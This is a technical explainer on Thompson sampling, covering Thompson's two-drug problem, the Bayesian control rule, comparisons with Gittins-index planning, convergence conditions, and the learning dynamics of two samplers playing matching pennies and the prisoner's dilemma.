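# How agents that use Thompson sampling interact: learning dynamics and equilibria

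## Thompson sampling, repeated games and equilibrium

Thompson sampling is a method for making the same kind of decision many times while still learning which choice is best. The agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about its environment. Before each decision, it draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the probabilities based on what it observes. Statisticians and computer scientists developed the method mainly for a single decision-maker facing unknown but fixed odds. It is harder to analyse when several agents use it in a shared environment, because each agent must then also learn how the others behave. Whether these agents settle into a stable pattern of play, and whether that pattern is a game-theoretic equilibrium, depends largely on what their hypotheses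 are about.

### Thompson's two drugs

William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in *Biometrika* in 1933. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his problem as finding out which of two drugs is better while giving the inferior one to as few patients as possible. A doctor who moves every patient to whichever drug is ahead may abandon the better drug for good after a few unlucky results. Thompson suggested that if P is the probability, given the results so far, that drug A is better, then a share P of the next patients should get A and the remaining 1 − P should get B.

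To derive P from patient records, suppose that each patient either recovers or does not, and that each drug has a fixed but unknown recovery rate. Before any trial, the doctor treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s recoveries and f failures with a drug, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the doctor's updated probability distribution over that drug's possible rates. This is a beta distribution, Beta(s + 1, f + 1), whose density at a rate x is proportional to x^s (1 − x)^f and whose mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose two of the five patients who took drug A recovered, and the only patient who took drug B did not.

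| Drug | Recoveries | Failures | Posterior | Mean rate | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 5/14 ≈ 0.36 |

Under Beta(1, 2), the probability that B's rate lies below x is 2x − x². Averaging this over A's posterior, where x has mean 3/7 and x² has mean 3/14, gives 6/7 − 3/14 = 9/14 for the last column.

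The doctor can skip the calculation by drawing one rate at random from each posterior and prescribing the drug with the larger draw. A's draw is larger with probability 9/14, so the sampling reproduces Thompson's split. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn that the draw is commonly mistaken for a simulated outcome for one patient, when it is a plausible recovery rate. If the doctor gives B and the patient recovers, B's posterior becomes Beta(2, 2), and the chance of choosing A next time falls from 0.64 to 0.40. If B had failed again, that chance would have risen to 0.76.

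In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) describes how he sampled with ball bearings. He shuffled bright and dull balls in a triangular box cut from a cardboard lid and let them line up. For the record above, the box would hold six bright balls for A and two dull ones for B, and the next patient would get A if the fourth bright ball came before the second dull one, which again has probability 9/14. Thompson tried the device on two imaginary treatments, one that always failed and one that failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, the treatment that always failed was used 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

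Thompson chose a share of exactly P for symmetry: it makes the probability of giving A when B is better equal to the probability of giving B when A is better. Each is P(1 − P), about 0.23 in the example, so the total probability of error is 0.46. This symmetry does not prove that the rule is optimal. A greedy doctor, who always prescribes the drug with the higher mean, would give A to the next patient and be wrong with probability 0.36. Thompson's rule has a higher risk of error for that patient, but it lets the doctor keep learning about B.

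Greedy choices can reduce reward in the long run. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the greedy agent did not always end up with the best one. If the worst option succeeds in its first two trials, its estimated success rate rises above 0.5, the estimate for the untried options, and the agent may never try them. A Bayes-optimal agent would also avoid this trap, because it maximises expected reward averaged over its whole posterior, including the value of future information. Exact solutions of this kind exist for problems as simple as Thompson's, but Ortega and Braun note that in general the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Thompson sampling only requires drawing a sample from the posterior and finding the best policy for it. Researchers mostly ignored the method for decades, until two influential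 articles demonstrated its performance in practice. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players face the same payoffs in every round. A strategy (or policy) is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of play. The simplest strategies ignore the history and use the same probabilities in every round. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the actions in a single round, and it is called pure if it puts all the probability on one action.

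Two small games are standard examples. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, order the four payoffs as t > r > p > s. A further condition, 2r > t + s, ensures that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Common values for t, r, p and s are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

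| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | r, r (3, 3) | s, t (0, 5) |
| **Player 1: defect** | t, s (5, 0) | p, p (1, 1) |

A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any alternative, given what the other players do. In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 earns on average 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Player 1's best response is therefore heads when q is above one half and tails when it is below. When q is one half, every strategy is a best response.

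A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In a two-player game with expected payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium if u₁(x*, y*) ≥ u₁(x, y*) for every strategy x, and u₂(x*, y*) ≥ u₂(x*, y) for every strategy y. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. In the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, played once, both players defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Each player then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

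Learning agents rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so many results use a looser notion. An ε-best response is a strategy whose value is within ε of the best possible, and if every player uses one, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose player 1 shows heads 50% of the time and player 2 shows heads 55% of the time. Player 1 earns 0 on average but could earn 0.1 by always showing heads. Player 2 earns 0 on average whatever it does, so their strategies form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

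Repeating a game can add equilibria that a single round does not have. Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. If a payoff k rounds in the future is multiplied by γ^k, with γ below 1, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 per round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). The two totals are equal at γ = 2/3, and when γ is at least 2/3, no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. Mutual tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is permanent mutual defection. A proof that agents reach some equilibrium of a repeated game therefore does not show whether they cooperate.

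### Bandit feedback and regret

So far the players have known the payoffs. Often they don't, and must learn them from bandit feedback, which means that an agent sees the payoff of the action it played but not what other actions would have given. The term comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a game, bandit feedback can come with more or less information about the other player. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) assumes that the learner sees both players' actions and one noisy payoff for that pair. In *No Algorithmic Collusion in Two-Player Blindfolded Game with Thompson Sampling* (Chen, Gao and Xiong, 2024), each player sees only its own actions and payoffs, and need not know that there is another player.

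Regret measures how much reward an agent has lost over time compared with some benchmark. In Thompson's problem the obvious benchmark is giving every patient the better drug. A game has several possible benchmarks, and they can give very different regrets, so a regret bound is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses. Suppose that in 100 rounds of matching pennies, player 2 alternates between heads and tails while player 1 always shows heads. Player 1 wins half the rounds and earns 0 in total. No fixed action would have earned more, so player 1's regret against the best fixed action is 0. A best response to player 2's strategy in each round would have won every time and earned 100, so player 1's regret against that benchmark is 100. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (Cohen, He and Wang, 2026) uses as its benchmark what a player would get in equilibrium if everyone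 knew the rules of the game. In matching pennies that is 0, so player 1's regret is again 0.

### What changes when the other player learns

Thompson assumed that a drug's recovery rate stays constant, so results from past patients are evidence about the next one. But a player who is also learning changes over time, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues identify as the central difficulty of the field. Each agent's best response depends on the other players' strategies, so it can change as they learn. If the others keep to fixed probabilities, single-agent methods are sufficient.

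Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Player 1 ignores player 2 and estimates only what heads is worth, as Chen and colleagues' players do for each of their actions. It starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and payoffs carry random noise of variance 1. Suppose player 1 shows heads 100 times while player 2 shows heads 80% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.6. Player 2 then adapts and shows heads only 20% of the time, and player 1 averages −0.6 over its next 100 plays of heads. Its estimate is now about 0. The posterior variance after N plays is 1/(N + 1), whatever the payoffs were, so the standard deviation is about 0.07. Player 1 is nearly certain that heads is worth about 0, while heads is losing an average of 0.6 per round. Its model is wrong because neither action has a constant expected payoff once the other player is learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge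 the same problem in their own setting.

An agent can also go wrong against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Suppose a player facing tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates at random with probability c in each round. Tit-for-tat copies the player's previous action, so it also cooperates with probability c. On average, cooperating then earns 3c and defecting earns 1 + 4c. Defection looks better at every value of c, so a learner who compares these averages will drift towards it, even though always cooperating would earn 3 per round and always defecting earns only about 1. The learner makes this mistake because none of its hypotheses allows its current action to affect later payoffs.

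A learning opponent is, in a sense, a more complicated case of the same thing, because its learning algorithm is itself a fixed rule for choosing what to do next based on everything it has seen. Ortega and Braun point out that nothing fundamental changes for an agent that has a correct model of how its environment adapts. But the opponent's rule may depend on beliefs about the agent, whose own rule depends on beliefs about the opponent, and it is far from obvious that any manageable set of hypotheses contains such rules.

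### What the posterior can be about

Much therefore depends on the choice of hypotheses. In matching pennies, a player who sees only its own payoffs can track the average return from heads and from tails. A player who knows the payoffs and sees the other's coin needs to track only how often the other shows heads. In Ortega and Braun's version, player 1 samples a value for this frequency and shows heads if the value is above one half. If the payoffs are uncertain, the hypotheses can be complete payoff tables. In Abe and colleagues' method, a single learner samples one table, finds an equilibrium for it and uses that equilibrium to choose both players' actions.

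Other environments have a state that changes over time. In Cohen and colleagues' game, each player controls its own position, which is also subject to random shocks and an unknown drift. Each player samples a value for the drift and plays the equilibrium strategy for that value until it samples again.

In the most general approach, each hypothesis describes everything the agent might face, including other players. In matching pennies, for example, one hypothesis could be that the other player copies the agent's previous choice of heads or tails. The agent then samples a policy for the whole interaction rather than just an action for the current round.

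| What the posterior is about | What the agent observes | What it plays after sampling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own actions' payoffs | Its own actions and their payoffs | The action with the highest sampled payoff | Chen and colleagues |
| The other's strategy | The other's actions; it already knows its own payoffs | A best response to the sampled strategy | Ortega and Braun, two-player case |
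| The payoff matrix | Both players' actions and a noisy payoff for that pair | An equilibrium strategy of the sampled matrix | Abe and colleagues |
| The rules by which the state changes | The path of its own state | The equilibrium strategy for the sampled rules, until the next draw | Cohen and colleagues |
| The whole environment, other agents included | Its own actions and everything that comes back | The policy that is optimal in the sampled environment | Ortega and Braun, general case |

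## How an agent samples a policy from its posterior

For a doctor choosing between two drugs, a sampled hypothesis only has to identify one drug. But an agent playing against tit-for-tat needs each hypothesis to come with a policy for the whole interaction, because its current action affects what happens later. Ortega and Braun extended Thompson sampling to this case in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008, final version 2010) and called the result the Bayesian control rule.

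### A weighted mixture of policies

Each hypothesis θ has a prediction model and a policy. The prediction model, P(o | θ, h, a), gives the probability of each observation o after a history h and an action a. The policy, π(a | θ, h), gives the probability of each action a after h. The designer usually chooses a policy that maximises expected reward in an environment that behaves as θ predicts.

An agent that knew the true θ would simply follow its policy. An uncertain agent has only a posterior w(θ | h), so it weights each policy by the probability of its hypothesis:

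P(a | h) = Σ_θ w(θ | h) π(a | θ, h)

This sum can be hard to compute when there are many hypotheses, but the agent can avoid computing it by drawing one θ from the posterior and then drawing an action from that hypothesis's policy. The probability of drawing a particular θ and then action a is w(θ | h) π(a | θ, h), and summing this over all θ gives the formula above. In Thompson's problem, θ is a pair of recovery rates, and its policy is to prescribe the drug with the higher rate. The pairs in which drug A has the higher rate had a total weight of 9/14, so A's chance of being chosen was 9/14.

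After seeing the observation o that follows action a, the agent updates its posterior and draws again:

w(θ | h, a, o) ∝ w(θ | h) P(o | θ, h, a)

Ortega and Braun derived the rule from a criterion that does not involve reward. Suppose a designer has a specialist agent for every θ and wants a single agent whose action probabilities q are as close as possible, on average, to those of the right specialist. They measure the distance by relative entropy, Σ_a π(a | θ, h) log [π(a | θ, h) / q(a)], which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the specialist's actions with a code designed for q. When this distance is averaged over the posterior, the only term that depends on q is −Σ_a P(a | h) log q(a), which is smallest when q equals P.

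For example, suppose one specialist always plays A and has weight 0.7, while another always plays B and has weight 0.3. The best q plays A 70% of the time. Always playing A would make the relative entropy infinite if the specialist who plays B were right. The criterion penalises a departure from the right specialist equally however much reward is lost, so there is no reason to expect the rule to maximise expected reward.

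### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The update includes the probability of the observation but not the probability π(a | θ, h) of the action under the hypothesis. A game in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why. One of two boxes contains a prize worth +1, and the other contains a frog worth −1. Under θ1, the prize is in box A, so θ1's policy is to open A. Under θ2, the prize is in box B, so θ2's policy is to open B. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/2.

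Suppose the agent draws θ1 and chooses A. If it counts this choice as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

w(θ1 | A) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The agent is now certain that the prize is in A, although the box is still closed. If it had drawn θ2, it would have become just as certain of B. If the agent that drew θ1 opens A and finds the frog, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, because θ1 predicted a prize and θ2's policy never opens A, so both have probability zero.

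| What has happened | Weight of θ1 if the choice counts as evidence | Weight of θ1 if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The agent has chosen A | 1 | 1/2 |
| A contained the prize | 1 | 1 |
| A contained the frog | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

The faulty calculation would be correct for someone watching an expert who knows where the prize is, because the expert's choice depends on θ. The agent doesn't know θ and chooses using only a random draw from its own posterior, so its action has the same probability under every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' rule. In causal inference, such an action is called an intervention. The agent still needs to remember its action, because a frog is evidence against θ1 only if it came from box A. Another player's moves are observations, so they count as evidence in the usual way.

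With noisy rewards, the mistake can last much longer. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Each hypothesis names one arm as the best, and its policy pulls that arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an agent counts its own choices as evidence, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Getting no reward multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so an unrewarded pull still doubles them. In two of three runs of 20 pulls, this agent settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those two it pulled that arm 19 times and got only five rewards. When the agent ignored the evidence of its own choices, 14 of the last 15 pulls across three runs went to the best arm.

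Most learning algorithms avoid this error without special treatment. Thompson's doctor updates on recoveries and failures, and the beta posterior does not depend on why a patient received a drug. Ortega and Braun show that the two updates agree when the agent follows a single deterministic policy, because its action is then the same under every hypothesis. The error is a danger for systems that learn to imitate experts from records that omit information the experts had. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a language model, which may become more confident in a guess if it treats its own sentence as if an informed person had written it. They expect the effect to be small when the other observations already reveal the missing information.

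### Sampling compared with Bayes-optimal planning

A Bayes-optimal agent looks for the policy that does best on average across its hypotheses. A sampler finds the best policy for each hypothesis separately and then mixes these policies. It therefore takes only actions that are optimal under at least one hypothesis, even if another action is better on average. Suppose the agent in the box game could look inside a box first, which would reduce its reward by 0.1. The prize is in A under θ1 and in B under θ2, so looking gives no useful information under either hypothesis. The sampler never looks and earns 0 on average, while a Bayes-optimal agent looks and earns 0.9.

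The computation needed for such planning grows quickly. With two actions, two observations and 20 rounds, a full search has to consider 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. The best-known exception is a bandit with independent arms, for which the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed reward per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm, with the freedom to switch to the guaranteed reward later. The optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index.

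Suppose an untested arm yields either 1 every round or 0 every round, with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A guaranteed reward of g per round is worth 10g in total. Trying the arm once and then keeping the better option is worth 5 + 4.5g, because half the time the agent gets 1 forever, worth 10, and half the time it gets 0 for one round and then g forever, worth 9g. The two options are equally good at g ≈ 0.91, which is the arm's index. The index is far above the arm's mean of 0.5 because the agent can keep using a good arm and abandon a bad one.

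Suppose the alternative to the new arm has a known payoff between 0 and 1. Until a Thompson sampling agent has tried the new arm, it chooses that arm with probability 1/2 in every round, regardless of the known payoff or how much future payoffs matter.

| Payoff of the familiar arm | Optimal choice | Total reward, optimal | Total reward, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Try the new arm at once | 8.60 | 8.55 |
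| 0.95 | Never try the new arm | 9.50 | 9.30 |

A Bayes-optimal agent gives up immediate reward to explore only if it has enough time left to benefit from what it learns. An agent that uses Thompson sampling explores because it is uncertain, without weighing the reward it gives up against the later benefit.

The losses in the table are small, but *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where they are large. One arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99. Of 100 other arms, one always gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. With γ = 0.9, finding the perfect arm adds only 0.1 in total, while each failed try loses 0.99, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm. The safe arm is not the best under any hypothesis, so the sampler never pulls it and tries about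 50 arms before finding the perfect one. Over 100 rounds, the sampler loses about 50 compared with always pulling the perfect arm, and the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1. If the agent valued the next 100,000 rounds equally, searching would be worthwhile, and the Bayes-optimal agent would search too.

Redrawing the hypothesis in every round can also prevent a sampler from completing a long plan. In an example from Ortega and Braun, the agent gets a reward only after playing A k times in a row in one environment, or B k times in a row in the other. A Bayes-optimal agent can identify the environment by playing A k times, because only one environment rewards that run. A sampler that starts with equal weights on the two environments learns nothing until it completes a run of k identical actions, so until then it chooses A or B at random each time. For k = 10, completing such a run takes 1,023 actions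 on average. The sampler can avoid this by following each sampled policy for several rounds before drawing again.

Gittins indices cannot always replace sampling. According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), the optimality proof depends on geometric discounting and an infinite horizon. The proof also requires that an arm change only when the agent pulls it, which may not hold if the payoffs depend on another player who is learning. Scully and Terenin note that computing the index is difficult even for Thompson's beta posteriors, because infinitely many posteriors are possible.

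Ortega and Braun compared sampling with the Gittins strategy on ten-armed bandits, averaging 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. The Gittins strategy earned clearly more in the early rounds, but both performed essentially the same by the end. Computing the Gittins indices in advance took several hours, while the sampler needed no advance computation. Their case for sampling is therefore strongest when finding the optimal policy takes too much computation. They add that planning commits the agent to a policy before it has any evidence that its prior is reasonable.

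### When a single sampler converges

Ortega and Braun proved that, in a fixed environment with true hypothesis θ* and a finite set of hypotheses, the sampler's action probabilities P(a | h) approach those of the right policy, π(a | θ*, h), with probability one. The proof assumes that θ* is among the hypotheses, that the agent can recover from early mistakes, and that hypotheses that make the same predictions have the same policy.

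The proof measures the evidence for θ* against each rival θ by the sum of log [P(o | θ*, h, a) / P(o | θ, h, a)] over all rounds. If this sum grows without limit, the rival's weight goes to zero. The proof first shows that the weight of θ* stays above some positive level, so the agent keeps returning to the right policy. The evidence against any rival that makes different predictions under that policy then grows without limit. The remaining rivals predict the same observations as θ* under the right policy, and by the last condition their policies also prescribe the same actions. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. For one class of environments with changing states, *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) later proved that the expected probability of sampling a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially.

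**The truth is among the hypotheses.** This assumption rules out environments that follow a pattern the agent has not considered. Suppose an agent playing matching pennies assumes that its opponent shows heads with some fixed probability, but the opponent alternates between heads and tails. The agent becomes increasingly certain that the probability is one half. It never discovers the policy that would win every round, because none of its hypotheses includes alternation.

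**Early mistakes are recoverable.** Leike and colleagues define recoverability in terms of reward. After a long period of even the worst behaviour, switching to the optimal policy must give nearly as much future reward as having followed it from the start. This rules out traps. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. The agent gives equal weight to this hypothesis and to the hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to cooperate forever, but if the opponent always cooperated, defecting would be better. Both hypotheses predict the same thing as long as the agent cooperates, so in each round until it defects, it has a 1/2 chance of sampling the wrong hypothesis and defecting. It then learns the truth and correctly defects from then on, but earns 1 per round instead of 3.

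Ortega and Braun's formal condition is different and in some ways much stricter. It requires the accumulated evidence to stay within a fixed distance of its mean, with high probability, however long the agent plays. Even coin tosses violate this. If the true probability of heads is 0.9 and under the rival hypothesis it is 0.1, the evidence after n tosses has a standard deviation of about 1.3√n, which eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The agent still learns the truth because the mean grows faster, by about 1.8 per toss. Leike and colleagues call the 2010 assumptions "arguably quite strong", and their proof shows that the weight of the truth stays away from zero without needing this condition.

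**Hypotheses with the same predictions have the same policy.** The formal version of this condition compares predictions only under the true hypothesis's policy, so it also excludes some cases in which sampling works. Suppose the left arm of a bandit gives a reward 60% of the time under both hypotheses, while the right arm gives one 50% of the time under the true hypothesis and 70% under its rival. The true hypothesis's policy is to pull the left arm, which never distinguishes the two, but the rival's policy is to pull the right arm. A sampler still learns which hypothesis is true, because it pulls the right arm whenever it draws the rival, and the rewards from that arm are evidence about which is correct.

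The condition is needed when neither policy produces evidence that separates the hypotheses. In matching pennies, two hypotheses might both predict that the opponent shows heads half the time, but the policy for one always plays heads and the policy for the other always plays tails. Both policies are best responses. No observation can change the relative weights of the two hypotheses, so the agent keeps mixing heads and tails in the proportions set by its prior. This doesn't lower its expected payoff against an opponent who shows heads half the time. But if the prior favours heads, an opponent who learns can notice the imbalance and exploit it.

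## Two agents that sample beliefs about each other's strategy

To study opponents who learn, Ortega and Braun replaced the fixed environment with a second agent that also uses Thompson sampling. Each agent knows the payoffs and can work out its best response to any strategy the other might use. Each assumes that the other chooses its actions with the same probabilities every round and tries to learn those probabilities, so neither models how the other learns.

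### Two coupled mixtures

Let θ be player 1's hypothesis about player 2's strategy, and let ξ be player 2's hypothesis about player 1's. In each round, player 1 draws θ from its posterior w₁ and plays the best response BR₁ to it, while player 2 does the same with ξ and w₂. Their chances of playing actions a and b are

P(a) = Σ_θ w₁(θ) BR₁(a | θ)

Q(b) = Σ_ξ w₂(ξ) BR₂(b | ξ)

Each formula is the weighted mixture of policies that a single sampler uses. The two are coupled because each player's actions are the other player's data.

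In matching pennies, θ is the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1 shows heads when its sampled θ is above one half, and player 2 shows heads when its sampled ξ is below one half. Ortega and Braun start both players with a uniform prior, so a player who has seen h heads and t tails has the posterior Beta(h + 1, t + 1). The first rounds might go like this:

| Round | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Coins shown |
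|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads, heads |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | heads, tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | heads, tails |
| 4 | 5/16 | 1/16 | |

By round 4, player 2 has seen three heads in a row and is almost certain to show tails. Player 1 has seen one head and two tails and has begun to favour tails too.

### Beliefs that confirm each other

Ortega and Braun look for a pair (θ*, ξ*) in which each hypothesis correctly predicts the other player. Player 2's response to ξ* must be the strategy θ*, and player 1's response to θ* must be ξ*. If both posteriors were concentrated on such a pair, neither player would see anything that changed its beliefs, and the two would "lock in".

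The condition uses relative entropy. If player 2 plays Q and player 1 predicts P, the prediction error is KL(Q‖P) = Σ_b Q(b) log [Q(b)/P(b)], which is zero only when P equals Q. At a locked-in pair, θ* must have a smaller error than every other prediction, and the same must hold for ξ*. Payoffs do not appear in this condition, but they determine the best responses. Player 2 plays θ* and player 1 responds optimally to it. The same holds with the roles reversed, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

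In matching pennies, the only such pair is therefore the game's one equilibrium, θ* = ξ* = 1/2. Every strategy is a best response there, so Ortega and Braun stipulate that each player then chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

The paper calls a locked-in pair a strict Nash equilibrium. That term usually means that a player who deviates alone is worse off, but in matching pennies such a player is no worse off. The difference affects stability. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that two drivers each choose left or right and earn 1 if they choose the same side. If both have chosen left for n rounds, each has the posterior Beta(n + 1, 1) and picks right with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. After ten rounds of left, the probability that neither ever picks right again is about 0.998. But in matching pennies, the more often player 1 shows heads, the more often player 2 shows tails.

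Ortega and Braun also point to a similarity with the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of a population grows if its payoff is above average. Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation, then divides by the average of these probabilities over all hypotheses. Because Nash equilibria are rest points of the replicator equation, Ortega and Braun suggest that equilibria might also emerge between samplers. However, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting well, regardless of the payoff its policy earns, and play that starts near a rest point may not move toward it.

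### A gap in the convergence argument

To show that beliefs near a locked-in pair move closer to it, Ortega and Braun first suppose that player 2 already plays Q = θ*. Let P be player 1's current prediction, and P_D its prediction after one more observation D. They want the average of KL(Q‖P_D) to be smaller than KL(Q‖P). In the updated prediction they keep only the term for θ*, which gives the bound

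average KL(Q‖P_D) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ −2 KL(Q‖P) − log w₁(θ*)

When w₁(θ*) is close to one, the right-hand side is usually positive, so the bound does not imply a decrease. They argue that it is negative because −log w₁(θ*) is then close to zero, but they do not check that KL(Q‖P) is usually much closer to zero. Let w₁(θ*) = 1 − δ, with δ small. Then −log w₁(θ*) is about δ. The prediction P differs from Q by an amount proportional to δ, so when both give positive probability to the same actions, KL(Q‖P) is proportional to δ², which is much smaller than δ.

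For example, suppose player 2 shows heads half the time. Player 1 gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that player 2 does this, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that player 2 shows heads 90% of the time.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prediction error KL(Q‖P) | 0.000032 |
| −log w₁(θ*) | 0.01005 |
| Bound on the expected change | +0.00999 |
| Expected error after one more round | 0.000052 |

The expected error rises by about 60%. A head raises the rival's weight from 0.01 to 0.018, and a tail lowers it to 0.002. Because the error grows with the square of this weight, it rises more after a head than it falls after a tail.

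The argument works better for pure equilibria. If player 2 always shows heads and the rival predicts heads with probability r, the error is about δ(1 − r). The bound is then negative whenever r is below one half.

Against a fixed opponent, the log weight of θ* never falls on average. Bayes' rule changes it by log [θ*(D)/P(D)], and the average of this change is KL(Q‖P), which is never negative. The log weight cannot rise above zero, so in the example the expected prediction errors of all future rounds add up to at most 0.01005. The error can rise at first, but in the long run it must go to zero.

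This guarantee fails when player 2 is still learning, because its current strategy Qₜ may differ from θ*. The average change in log weight is then KL(Qₜ‖P) − KL(Qₜ‖θ*), so θ* gains weight on average only when it predicts player 2 better than player 1's whole mixture does. Ortega and Braun suggest that their argument extends to a player 2 whose beliefs are already close to ξ*, but the extension relies on the same bound. The argument also doesn't cover their matching-pennies example, because a uniform prior gives no weight to the single point θ* = 1/2, which makes −log w₁(θ*) infinite.

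### Beliefs settle, but play does not

In their simulation of matching pennies, Ortega and Braun plotted the posterior means of θ and ξ for a single run, along with each player's average reward. They concluded that the players converge to the Nash equilibrium. But neither plot gives the probability that a player chooses heads in the current round. A further calculation, again not in their paper, shows that this probability can behave very differently from the plotted quantities.

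Let S be the number of heads minus the number of tails that player 2 has shown in n rounds. Player 1's posterior has a mean of about 1/2 + S/(2n) and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The mean is therefore about S/√n standard deviations above one half, and player 1 shows heads with probability about Φ(S/√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The mean approaches one half if S/n goes to zero, but player 1's play approaches an even mix only if S/√n also goes to zero.

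| Rounds | Heads shown by player 2 | Player 1's posterior mean | Player 1's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 0.549 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 0.505 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 0.5005 | 0.84 |

Imbalances of this size are common. If player 2 tossed a fair coin each round, S/√n would be approximately standard normal, however large n became. In a late round, player 1's chance of heads would therefore be about equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

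When both players learn, the beliefs converge, and a result about single learners helps to prove it. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) analysed the same rule that player 1 uses, as a way of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. The rule's regret, meaning its expected number of errors beyond those of the best constant prediction, is at most of order √T on any sequence of T bits. The regret is largest when zeros and ones alternate, and at most 1 when all the copies of the more common bit come first. On 100 alternating bits, the rule makes 53.5 errors on average, compared with 50 for a constant prediction.

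Let S₁ and S₂ be the number of heads minus the number of tails that each player has played after T rounds. Player 1's best fixed action would have earned |S₂|, so by the bound of Lewi and colleagues, player 1 earns at least |S₂| − C√T on average, for some constant C. Likewise, player 2 earns at least |S₁| − C√T on average. The payoffs sum to zero, so adding the two bounds gives |S₁| + |S₂| ≤ 2C√T on average. Divided by T, this bound goes to zero, so both posterior means approach one half. The bound of Lewi and colleagues applies even if the opponent reacts to the player's moves, because it holds for every sequence of opponent moves and the rule's probabilities depend only on the opponent's past moves.

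Play, however, keeps changing. Near the equilibrium, S₁ tends to rise when S₂ is positive, and S₂ tends to fall when S₁ is positive. This makes the point (S₁, S₂) circle the origin without moving inwards, while the randomness of the individual coins pushes it outwards. S₁² + S₂² grows by about 2 per round, and so roughly in proportion to n, which means that S₁/√n and S₂/√n cannot both go to zero. A full circle takes about 8√n rounds when the swings are small.

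The strategies that the players are actually using therefore do not converge, so there is no last-iterate convergence. An opponent who knew that player 1 would show heads with probability 0.84 could earn 0.68 on average in that round by showing tails. But each tail reduces the imbalance that the opponent is exploiting, and the opponent can rebuild it only by showing heads, which loses on average. Over T rounds, such an opponent can gain only on the order of √T. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) notes that most results of this kind concern the frequencies over the whole run and do not establish what players do in the last round.

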